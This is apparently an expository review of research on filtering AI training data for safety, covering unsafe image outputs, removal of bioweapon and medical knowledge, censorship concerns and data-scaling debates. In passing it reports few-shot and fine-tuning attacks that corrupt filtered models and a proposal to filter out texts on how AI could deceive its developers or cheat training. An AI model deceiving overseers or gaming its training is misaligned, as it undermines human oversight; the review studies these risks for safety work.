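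Friedrich and colleagues say that filtering removes about 35% of the risk under adversarial prompts, but this compares the clean model with the 5% model, which they had contaminated on purpose. Filtering the dataset as collected lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a drop of about a fifth. That is the better estimate of what a developer would gain from filtering a dataset like this one.

About 1% of the images generated from harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data. OpenAI had worried about graphic images appearing unprompted, and this evidence suggests that filtering makes little difference to how often that happens. However, each model produced only 5 to 15 unsafe images from the 1,000 harmless prompts, too few to detect a small effect of filtering.

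The finding that models trained on clean data produce fewer unsafe images looks solid. The researchers trained five models on clean data and five on the data as collected, changing only the random starting point, and had each model generate its images five times. The unsafe rate ranged from 11.4% to 20.1% for the clean models and from 20.6% to 22.9% for the others, so the ranges did not overlap. How often a clean model produces unsafe images is much less certain. With three other classifiers, the clean model's unsafe rate was 9.2%, 9.2% and 19.3%, although it was lower than the more contaminated models' rates in every case.

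Filtering also worked better on some harms than on others. Nudity and sexual content in the output rose most reliably with the share of unsafe images in the training data, whereas hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but output involving weapons was only 0.8 points higher in the model trained on the data as collected than in the one trained on clean data. A model probably has to see nudity to draw it well, but whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. These results lend some support to OpenAI's move towards narrower filters.

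### Why a clean dataset still produced unsafe images

The clean model was trained on no images that LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe, yet about one in six of its outputs was unsafe. The simplest explanation is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images. To check, Friedrich and colleagues kept only the images that all four classifiers rated safe, discarding another 14.7% of the data, and trained again. The share of unsafe outputs fell to 13.6%.

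They conclude that mislabelling can't explain the floor, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images in the original clean dataset. That seems right for most of the floor, but 1.0% is not negligible, since the original 1.2% added four points in their own results. Missed images probably account for the three points that the stricter filter removed, but the remaining 13.6% needs another explanation.

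The floor doesn't seem to come from training on AI-made pictures. A model trained on 1.5 million real web images, filtered by LlavaGuard in the same way, had a higher unsafe output rate of 23.1%. The smaller number of images probably didn't cause the increase, because a model trained on only 769,000 of the AI-made pictures had a rate of 15.3%.

The text encoder accounts for some of the unsafe output that remains after filtering. Developers usually take an encoder that someone else trained and leave it unchanged, so filtering the images doesn't affect what the encoder learned from its own training data. Friedrich and colleagues replaced their encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of the widely used CLIP encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. With clean training images, unsafe output fell from 16.6% to 9.6%, compared with 14.7% for ordinary CLIP. Unlike filtering, changing the encoder may have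 made the images less appealing. On ImageReward, an automatic score meant to predict which images people prefer, the models with CLIP and SafeCLIP scored about −1.49 and −1.48, against −1.23 for the original.

The researchers then looked for a single direction in the original encoder's output that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removed it. Unsafe output was 15.6% before the removal and 16.8% after, so that direction did not explain the problem. They suspect that the image model assembles unsafe pictures from harmless parts, just as someone who can draw red liquid and a person lying down can draw a murder victim. They reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly.

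Testing one image per prompt also understates what a persistent user could get. When the clean model generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts, 43% of the prompts produced an unsafe image at least once, although only 2% did so every time.

### What filtering cost, and what fine-tuning undid

Filtering barely changed image quality. FID was 28.1 for the clean model and 27.9 for the one trained on unfiltered data, and scores for how well images match their prompts and for predicted human preference were also nearly the same. But this was a mild test, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the images. OpenAI removed about 5% for DALL·E 2, and Stability AI's first filter removed enough for users to notice. None of the three scores measures who appears in the pictures, so they probably would not have shown the change OpenAI saw with "a ceo".

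Fine-tuning on safe images removed most of the safety benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers had rated safe, as a developer might do to improve a product's style. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the data as collected, so the advantage from filtering shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The researchers think that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, including at drawing unsafe things. OpenAI's argument for strict filtering assumed that a developer could safely add what was missing later, but this result suggests that even harmless additions can undo some of the protection.

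In this experiment, the expectation that filtering would have no drawbacks held up better than the expectation that it would remove harm. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial systems. Friedrich and colleagues tested one family of models, with up to 3.6 billion parameters, on at most about eight million distinct images, while DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions. Their first author works at Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, though the results are hardly favorable to the industry.

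The finding about harm is the better supported of the two, because it agrees with OpenAI's experience and with a separate experiment. Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch without pictures of children to test whether this would stop people from making abuse images, using a harmless stand-in for the forbidden content. Filtering gave limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models, because fine-tuning could restore the missing concept even after a perfect filter. The filtered models also had trouble with related subjects such as playgrounds, and with young women when the prompt was "woman" or "mother". The finding that filtering doesn't make models worse therefore seems reliable only for small removals like the 1.2% in *No Safe Dose*, and not for filters that remove a whole subject.

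## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of a model without harming its other abilities?

Filtering out toxic or unsafe material gave mixed results, but dangerous scientific knowledge may be an easier target. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, executive director of the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI, had long wondered whether never teaching a model how to build a biological weapon could stop it from helping someone do so. Her lab and the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of this in August 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a similar study the same month, and a third experiment followed in early 2026.

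### Filtering biology out of the training text

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter using 24,453 biology papers. The makers of WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, had collected these papers as material for models to forget.

1. A language model read 15,231 of the papers and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. The researchers had it check each term again and dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A program then searched the training documents and flagged any that contained at least two of the terms.
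2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which to remove. Its training examples were mostly scientific papers, but the web also holds lectures, news and exams, so the researchers had a model rewrite some of the papers in those forms.

The keyword search takes little computing, and it left only about a tenth of the documents for the classifier to read. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

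However, the researchers used the classifier sparingly or not at all for the paper's two main models. For the "strong" filter, they removed every document that the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents (roughly 35 million of 410 million). For the "weak" filter, they did the same in pretraining, but used both the keywords and the classifier in the final phase of training, which covers 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They replaced the documents removed in that phase with ones that the keywords had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still read plenty of science.

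A keyword list also flags documents it isn't meant to catch. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme widely used to copy DNA, and the strong filter would discard a web page that mentioned both. In a test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of what it flagged was a real target. The test set was full of borderline cases, so the figures for ordinary web text may differ. The researchers chose to over-filter, but when they used both stages and required the classifier to be at least 50% confident, the filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

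### What the filtered models could still do

The answers to many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues first had to filter the questions. Three language models that saw only the options chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. In one question about an influenza enzyme, for example, the correct option is the longest and most detailed. The researchers set aside the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question.

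The unfiltered model scored 73% on the questions set aside to repair the test and 43% on the rest. The strongly filtered model scored 49% on the set-aside questions, although it was trained on very little of the relevant biology. Its 40% on the original test therefore overstates its knowledge of the subject.

In the version of the test that hides the options, the researchers counted as the model's choice the answer to which it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

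The table shows results for the repaired tests and for general ability. The last column gives the average score on MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense.

| Filter | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Strong (keywords only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
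| Weak (classifier added in the final phase) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored at or near chance with the options hidden, but about ten points above chance with the options visible, perhaps because some clues survived the repair. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap stayed the same.

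Another experiment gives reason to be cautious about the scores. The team had Claude rewrite the biology papers to be full of errors and trained models on them, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to learn. This often raised the filtered models' scores. The models could not have learned correct virology from false papers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made them familiar enough with the subject's language to guess better.

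Outside biology, the average score fell by half a point with the strong filter and rose with the other filters. Such small differences mean little, because the paper reports the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another. It's also hard to see why removing virology would make a model better at finishing stories. The safest conclusion is that any general loss was too small for these tests to detect.

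### How Anthropic got to "33%"

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of Anthropic models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data with the same number of examples. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the dangerous-knowledge questions correctly, and the filtered model 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above chance:

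- Without the filter, 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- With the filter, 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
- 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, so the filter removed 33% of the advantage over guessing.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, but a fall of 2.9 points means only about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. Each score has a margin of ±0.4, so if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The team picked this result from several filter settings by comparing scores on the same tests, which may make it look slightly better than it is.

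By the same formula, the strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed 42% of the model's advantage over guessing on the repaired questions with options shown, and the weak one removed 50%. The two studies used different tests and models, so the comparison is rough, but both filters removed a substantial part of the measured knowledge and neither removed all of it.

Anthropic's filtered model showed no significant loss in code, prose, mathematics, general knowledge, or school and college chemistry and biology. When the team made the filter too aggressive, performance in chemistry and biology declined first.

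### Why the best classifier failed on real text

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of identifying dangerous documents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of harmful content and asked it to flag matching documents. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples, and checked documents against a list of sensitive names.

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so it made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version of it without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. The large prompted model did best on this artificial set, with an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

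The large model took too much computing power to run on the whole training collection, so the team used the small model for the full scan and, in one version, added the large model as a second step. That version failed, and the model trained on its data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. The small model alone worked best, and adding the list of names did not consistently help.

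Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, while fine-tuning lets a model learn it from examples. Their test may also have favoured the large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because it was sorting documents that it, or a close variant, had written. Each document was also a neat answer to an exam question, whereas real pages often mix useful science, news and speculation. Deciding which real pages would teach a model something dangerous is therefore harder.

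### Filtering single tokens

Both August 2025 studies removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead, partly because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from occasional French phrases quoted in its English training documents.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computer security. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, some of which people can describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and also labelled neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This was too slow to run on all the training data, so they used the labels to train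 a small classifier that reads the context on both sides of each token.

They then tried two ways of filtering. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

To compare filters, they measured the models' loss on medical articles. They then worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

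slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When the researchers chose cut-offs that gave the same medical loss, token filtering harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

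The slowdown grew with model size. A model's loss usually falls as a power of the computing *C* spent on training. Suppose the loss on medical text is a·C^(−b) without filtering and a′·C^(−b′) with it. If we find the computing at which the unfiltered model matches the filtered one, we get

slowdown = (a′/a)^(1/b) × C^(1 − b′/b)

Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly on medicine than unfiltered ones as they scale, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size widens. This is good news for filtering, but safety depends on how much the filtered model knows in absolute terms. If filtered models still improve with scale at all, a larger one will learn more medicine than a smaller one.

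The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks. The largest model was trained with about 100 times as much compute as the smallest, so matching a model trained with 7,000 times less seems to require extending the trend line well past the smallest one. Token filtering beat document filtering at every size, so the ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on that extension.

Other tests also showed that the filtered models had lost much of their medical knowledge. They scored around chance on two medical exams. On everyday health questions, Claude judged the answers of the models trained with token filtering at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly, but scores in the other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall.

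The results depend heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a few extra errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter cut-off can make up for a poor classifier, and larger models are less affected by losing the extra harmless text that this removes.

### What "no cost" was measured on

The claim that filtering has no side effects depends on which abilities researchers test, and all three teams mostly tested abilities where a loss would be small or hard to see.

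Tests for side effects can miss losses in subjects close to the target. O'Brien and colleagues left two MMLU subjects, virology and medical genetics, out of their checks for side effects because these overlap with the dangerous-knowledge questions. That makes sense for testing whether the filter hit its target, but a medical student who wanted help with virology would notice the loss, and neither the dangerous-knowledge questions nor the side-effect checks would record it. The problem is clearer with Rathi and Radford's medical filter, because almost everything it removed was useful knowledge.

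The models were also small. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 44.9% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. They stopped training once it passed 50% on the original biology test, while open models of similar size from other developers scored between 61% and 72%. Filtering can do little harm to advanced biology in a model that would learn little of it anyway, but it might do much more harm in a large model that would otherwise learn research-level biology.

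Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams and measures of how well models predict text. These tests can show whether a model recognises a fact, but not whether it can plan an experiment, find a fault in someone's protocol or carry out a long research task. Casper and colleagues also ask whether filtering one subject could have large, unintended effects on another, a question nobody has settled.

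Three teams using different filters and different targets found no clear loss in abilities far from the subject they removed, which supports the weaker expectation that filtering would spare unrelated abilities. The stronger expectation, that filtering would harm no other abilities at all, was wrong. Rathi and Radford measured a small loss in biology, and Anthropic's stricter filters damaged chemistry and biology.

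### How precisely can a filter cut?

The main disagreement about filtering is about where to draw the line between dangerous and useful science. Sceptics argue that removing only text about weapons may achieve little, because a capable model can work out the missing parts from general chemistry and biology, or look them up. They also argue that removing enough science to prevent this would make the model much less useful to researchers and doctors.

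*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, Kyle O'Brien, has been more hopeful. In his notes on the forum LessWrong (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026), he considers whether a filter could remove knowledge of hacking without harming ordinary programming. He thinks this may be difficult, but says he once thought the same about biology. A reader objected that a model could work out how a bomb functions from basic physics if someone described the desired effect without using the word "bomb". The reader thought the only way to prevent this would be to remove the physics or weaken the model's reasoning. O'Brien could not answer this objection from his experiments, because his models were too weak to make such deductions.

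The filters that had large effects were broad. O'Brien and colleagues discarded a twelfth of their documents, and Rathi and Radford removed all of medicine. Anthropic's team tuned its filter to preserve the model's knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the filter removed only a third of the model's measured advantage over guessing. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude from the research so far that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science, but not when it removes only niche topics. This supports the sceptics' point about narrow filters, but it doesn't settle how much useful science a broad filter has to remove.

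Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and giving trusted users, such as vetted biologists, a fully capable one. A developer could make the capable model by training the filtered one on the missing material. Rathi and Radford expect this training to be fairly efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. Offering both models would reduce the harm filtering does to science if a company controls access to its models, but it doesn't help a developer who publishes the weights.

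### Does filtering work for knowledge but not for behaviour?

Filtering training data worked well against knowledge of biology, but in the earlier experiments on toxic text, cleaner data made some models easier to provoke into abuse or harmful compliance. This contrast led O'Brien and colleagues to hypothesize that filtering works for knowledge but fails for propensities.

To test the second half of this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had trained, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They used several kinds of attack and counted how often each model complied with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to corrupt by fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was much easier to corrupt with few-shot prompting, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying.

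The result fits the hypothesis, but it isn't a strong test. It involves one pair of small models, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against applying it to large ones. The grading also mixed knowledge with behaviour, which the hypothesis separates, since a compliant response scored higher if it was also correct. The evidence on knowledge came from models four times larger, with a different filter. A better experiment would train models of the same size on the same collection of text, filtering out a subject for some and a behaviour for others.

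Rathi and Radford found some independent support for this when they fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. So a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about.

Their explanation is that refusing medical questions only requires a model to detect unfamiliar words. Recognising toxicity is harder because the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences, so the model has to learn what makes the context abusive. But the filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to discuss one and refuse the other. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

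The distinction between knowledge and propensity therefore seems useful but incomplete. If niche scientific topics are hard to filter out, as Casper and colleagues report, then filtering doesn't work equally well on all factual knowledge. Its success probably also depends on whether a model can piece the facts together from the remaining text.

Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or cheat on its training, which might leave models less able to do so and less inclined to try. If O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis is right, this should reduce the ability more than the inclination. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to both, but didn't test this.

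### Could the same filters serve a censor?

A method for filtering out information about pathogens could also filter out information about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that methods for making AI safe are tools that anyone can use for any purpose, and that governments and companies are already using them to control information. They want researchers to consider who else will use their methods, but not to stop their work.

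They regard filtering before training as the most demanding form of control because it requires access to the whole training process, a great deal of computing and skilled staff. It is also the most thorough, because a model can't repeat what it never read unless someone supplies the information later. Simple keyword lists can remove particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints. Better language models are making these classifiers easier to build.

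Ball and Hackemann's main example is China. Citing press reports, they describe companies that remove "problematic" material from their training data and compile lists of sensitive keywords to enforce official values. In 2023 the authorities also blocked Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models and datasets, while the Communist Party's newspaper prepared an approved body of text for training. Western models also sometimes leave out politically sensitive information when asked questions in simplified Chinese, because much of the available Chinese text has already been through state censorship.

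It is harder to say how much safety research adds to this danger. Keyword censorship is much older than language models, and a government that controls a developer can have it train the model to refuse certain questions, which takes less work than filtering. But refusals are fairly easy to remove from an open-weight model, while filtering is attractive for safety because users can't easily undo it, and a censor would value it for the same reason. The work on filtering tokens also adds some danger, because Rathi and Radford showed that even rough labels for whole documents can train a classifier to remove individual words.

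Publishing what a filter removes would let outsiders check it, but would be unsafe when the material is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution. Outsiders can therefore inspect the method and could run the filter themselves. If a company releases neither its code nor its data, outsiders can't tell whether its filter removes biosecurity risks or political content.

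### What developers do now

Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories now use some basic form of data filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and others. O'Brien and colleagues similarly noted in 2025 that developers said they removed harmful content, but none of these developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

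Filtering that works in research papers won't necessarily work in products. Casper and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI staff that found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight models the company released in 2025. They suspect that the result depends on the filter's details, but they can't compare the cases properly because model cards omit so much.

By autumn 2026, developers of much stronger open-weight models were presenting filtering as a safety measure. A commenter on O'Brien's notes gives the example of Moonshot, a Chinese company that says it filtered the training data for a new Kimi model to limit its hacking ability. The commenter describes the results on Moonshot's own tests as weak. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked the AI Security Institute why anyone needs to train these models on everything in the world.

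O'Brien has become more cautious about filtering, even as interest in it has grown. He now worries that *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" and thinks filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can train the missing knowledge back in or supply it in a prompt. In 2025 he doubted that supplying it in a prompt would matter much, since anyone able to find the information could read it without a model's help. He changed his mind after using AI agents to run his own experiments. They make him far more productive even though he already knows how to program, and he expects an attacker who already has the right documents could benefit in the same way.

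## Does a large enough dataset make up for bad data?

In 2021 a team at Google suggested that a big enough dataset makes much of the work of filtering unnecessary. Critics later called this idea "scale beats noise".

### The claim and its best case

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, trained a model called ALIGN to match pictures with descriptions. They collected 1.8 billion images from the web, each with its alt-text, the short description that a web page attaches to an image. Alt-text is often useless, and one image in their data came with the words "thumbnail for version as of 21". Heavy cleaning had left an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, with only about three million pairs. Jia and colleagues skipped most of that cleaning and reported that "the scale of our corpus can make up for its noise".

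ALIGN turns each image and each text into a list of numbers. Training moves the lists of a matching pair closer together and pushes the lists of mismatched pairs apart. A wrong caption moves an image's list in the wrong direction. But if the errors are random, they push in many directions, while the correct captions for motorcycle images all push the same way. Given enough pairs, the errors should roughly cancel out.

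Jia and colleagues tested this by training the same model on different amounts of cleaned and noisy data. The table shows how often the model picked the right caption for a photograph, and how often it recognised a photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, by finding the most similar labelled picture.

| Training data | Right caption chosen | ImageNet photographs recognised |
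|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | 18.9% | 48.7% |
| Noisy data, 3 million pairs | 8.1% | 41.3% |
| Noisy data, 6 million pairs | 15.8% | 47.9% |
| Noisy data, 12 million pairs | 23.8% | 51.4% |
| Noisy data, about 180 million pairs | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Noisy data, all 1.8 billion pairs | 55.4% | 69.3% |

The noisy data was much worse than the cleaned data at equal size. Four times as much noisy data beat the cleaned data on both tests, and uncleaned web data is easy to get in far larger quantities. This is strong evidence for the claim as Jia and colleagues made it.

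However, the gains shrank as the data grew, and the last tenfold increase added only 3.4 points on captions. A smaller version of the model gained almost nothing from that increase (36.7% to 37.4%), so extra data helped only when the model was large enough. The experiment compared a large noisy dataset with a small clean one from elsewhere. It did not test training on only the best part of the 1.8 billion pairs, which a developer with that much data could also do.

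The claim was also narrower than it is often understood to be. Jia and colleagues mostly use "noise" to mean captions that don't fit their images. They also removed pornographic images, captions shared by more than ten images, and captions that were very short or very long. They warned that harmful alt-text could reinforce harms, and that the data might need balancing to avoid reinforcing stereotypes.

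The phrase "scale beats noise" comes from *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), which used it to describe a wider attitude in the field. Birhane and her colleagues thought researchers had come to treat careful curation as a costly burden that more data could remove. They doubted that correct captions elsewhere in a dataset would average out the wrong ones.

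### What happened when the training budget was the same

A fair test of datasets uses the same model and the same amount of training for each. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up a public competition on these terms. It supplied 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web and fixed the training code and the number of pairs used in training, counting repeats. Participants could change only the data. If a filter kept a quarter of the pairs, the model went through them four times instead of once. The researchers tested each model on 38 tasks.

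The best filter tested raised accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool. Combining the two most promising filters produced a dataset called DataComp-1B, which the table below compares with older datasets. Every model in the table had the same design and saw about 13 billion pairs in training, counting repeats. None had trained on ImageNet itself.

| Dataset | Different pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
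|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private dataset for its CLIP model | 0.4 billion | 75.5% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 79.2% |

For a fixed amount of computing, the choice of data mattered far more than its quantity. LAION-2B holds almost six times as many image-text pairs as LAION-400M, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. OpenAI's dataset, no bigger than LAION-400M, gave higher accuracy than both. A much larger model, trained on LAION-2B with nine times the computing, reached only 78.5%.

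These results don't show the effect of harmful content, because Gadre and colleagues had already removed it from their "unfiltered" pool, which was unfiltered only for quality. They discarded about 19% of the 16.8 billion downloaded pairs for containing explicit images or unsafe text, and blurred the faces in the rest.

### Why the best filter depends on the training budget

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that filtering can help in a short training run and hurt in a longer one. The researchers took DataComp's pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and, with a filter like LAION's, kept the roughly 10% whose image and caption matched best. When the model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave results 7.5 points better than the unfiltered data, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, when the model had trained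 on each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered data gave better results.

A pair teaches the model less each time it comes round. Goyal and colleagues start from a common formula for a model's error *y* after it has seen *n* examples:

y = a·n^b + d

Here *d* is the error that no amount of data removes, and *b* is a negative number that shows how useful the data is. Further below zero is better. For the best tenth of the pool *b* was −0.18, and for the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. They then assume that *b* shrinks with each repeat, so that the value on the (k+1)th viewing is

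b(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. In their experiments, the best tenth of the pool became less useful after four passes than the fourth-best tenth was on first sight.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a pool holds 20 good documents and 80 mediocre ones. The first reading of a good document is worth 10 points, the first reading of a mediocre one is worth 4, and each further reading of the same document is worth half as much as the one before. One developer trains only on the good documents, and another draws evenly from the whole pool without repeats.

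| Readings the budget allows | Good documents only | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 104 |
| 60 | 350 | 312 |
| 100 | 388 | 520 |

With 20 readings, the first developer reads each good document once and gets 20 × 10 = 200 points. The second reads 4 good and 16 mediocre documents and gets 40 + 64 = 104. With 100 readings, the first developer reads every good document five times, and the fifth reading of each is worth less than a point. The second is still reading new material, so it gets more points. Filtering does worse here only because good documents are scarce. If the pool held 100 good documents, the first developer would get 1,000 points from 100 readings.

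This also explains why Gadre and colleagues found that filters ranked in much the same order at every scale they tried. They increased the pool and the budget tenfold together, so the ratio between the two never changed.

Goyal and colleagues found that filtering still helped at large training budgets, though the best filter became less strict as the budget grew. Their formulas favoured keeping the best 10% of the pool up to about 100 million examples seen, the best 20% up to about 350 million, and the best 30% after that. At 640 million, the largest budget they tested, a filter that discarded 70% of the pairs did best among the cut-offs they compared. The unfiltered data had beaten a filter that was too strict for the budget. Goyal and colleagues warn that their estimates come from one pool size and may not hold for a pool a hundred times larger.

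### Newer results for language models

CLIP models may go through their data 30 or 40 times, and ALIGN went through its data about 12 times. Language models rarely repeat theirs more than three or four times, so repetition should matter less for them. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied the DataComp approach to text. Several teams have since studied whether the best filter for a language model also changes with its training budget, and they disagree.

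In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked web documents by how closely they matched the tests the model would later take. They trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of the documents and on all of them. The strictest filter worked best with little training compute, and lighter filters overtook it one after another as compute grew. No model trained on the same document twice, so repetition can't explain this. The researchers suggest that small models need carefully selected text, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text. The shift towards lighter filters was much slower when they kept the model the same size and only trained it for longer, which supports this explanation.

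*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a similar experiment that ranked documents differently, using a classifier trained to recognise high-quality text. The researchers saw no clear trend in the best cut-off after allowing for noise in the results. They think the earlier finding probably rests on extrapolation from smaller budgets.

The strongest recent support for scale is *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). Its main finding is that using no filter at all can be best for language models, though not that it always is. The researchers contrast this with Goyal and colleagues' recommendation of looser filters at large budgets, and say that the number of parameters in the model is critical to their result. The result also seems to depend on a shortage of data.

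In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training data. With cleaner data, a much smaller model reached the same performance, which suggests that better data can replace some of the computing. But performance declined only gradually as the data got worse, and moderate corruption did little harm, roughly as Jia and colleagues would have predicted for random errors.

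Teams may disagree partly because they define good data and measure success differently. One study discussed in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that a quality filter can raise scores on standard tests without improving how well the model predicts high-quality text. A team that looks at test scores could therefore recommend a filter that a team measuring text prediction would reject.

When the goal is ability, a larger dataset can make up for random noise if good data is scarce compared with the training budget and the model is large enough. Otherwise, a well-chosen smaller dataset usually works better. This claim is narrower than the one people took from ALIGN, but large developers may well meet both conditions.

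### Did the larger dataset contain more hate?

Random errors may cancel out in a large dataset, but hateful captions mostly repeat the same stereotypes, so there is no reason to expect them to. To test what happened to hateful text as LAION grew, Birhane and colleagues compared the 400 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M with the more than two billion in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B.

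The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en. They ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aimed at a particular group, or aggressive. Captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three measures made up 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en sample.

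That is an increase of about 15%, but Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious "nearly 12%" because they compared the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset (0.304%) with the lowest plausible rate for the larger one (0.341%). Sampling error therefore does not explain the difference. The larger dataset also scored higher at every cut-off they used. The rate rose from about 3.0 captions per thousand to about 3.4, and because the dataset also grew, they estimate that the number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

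It is less clear that size caused the increase. LAION kept only pairs whose image and caption matched well enough, and it lowered the required score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and say the larger collection may also have drawn on worse parts of the web. If LAION had collected more of the same material, the rate should have stayed about the same. But a developer who wants five times as much data may have to accept lower standards to get it, and in that case the pursuit of scale indirectly caused the increase.

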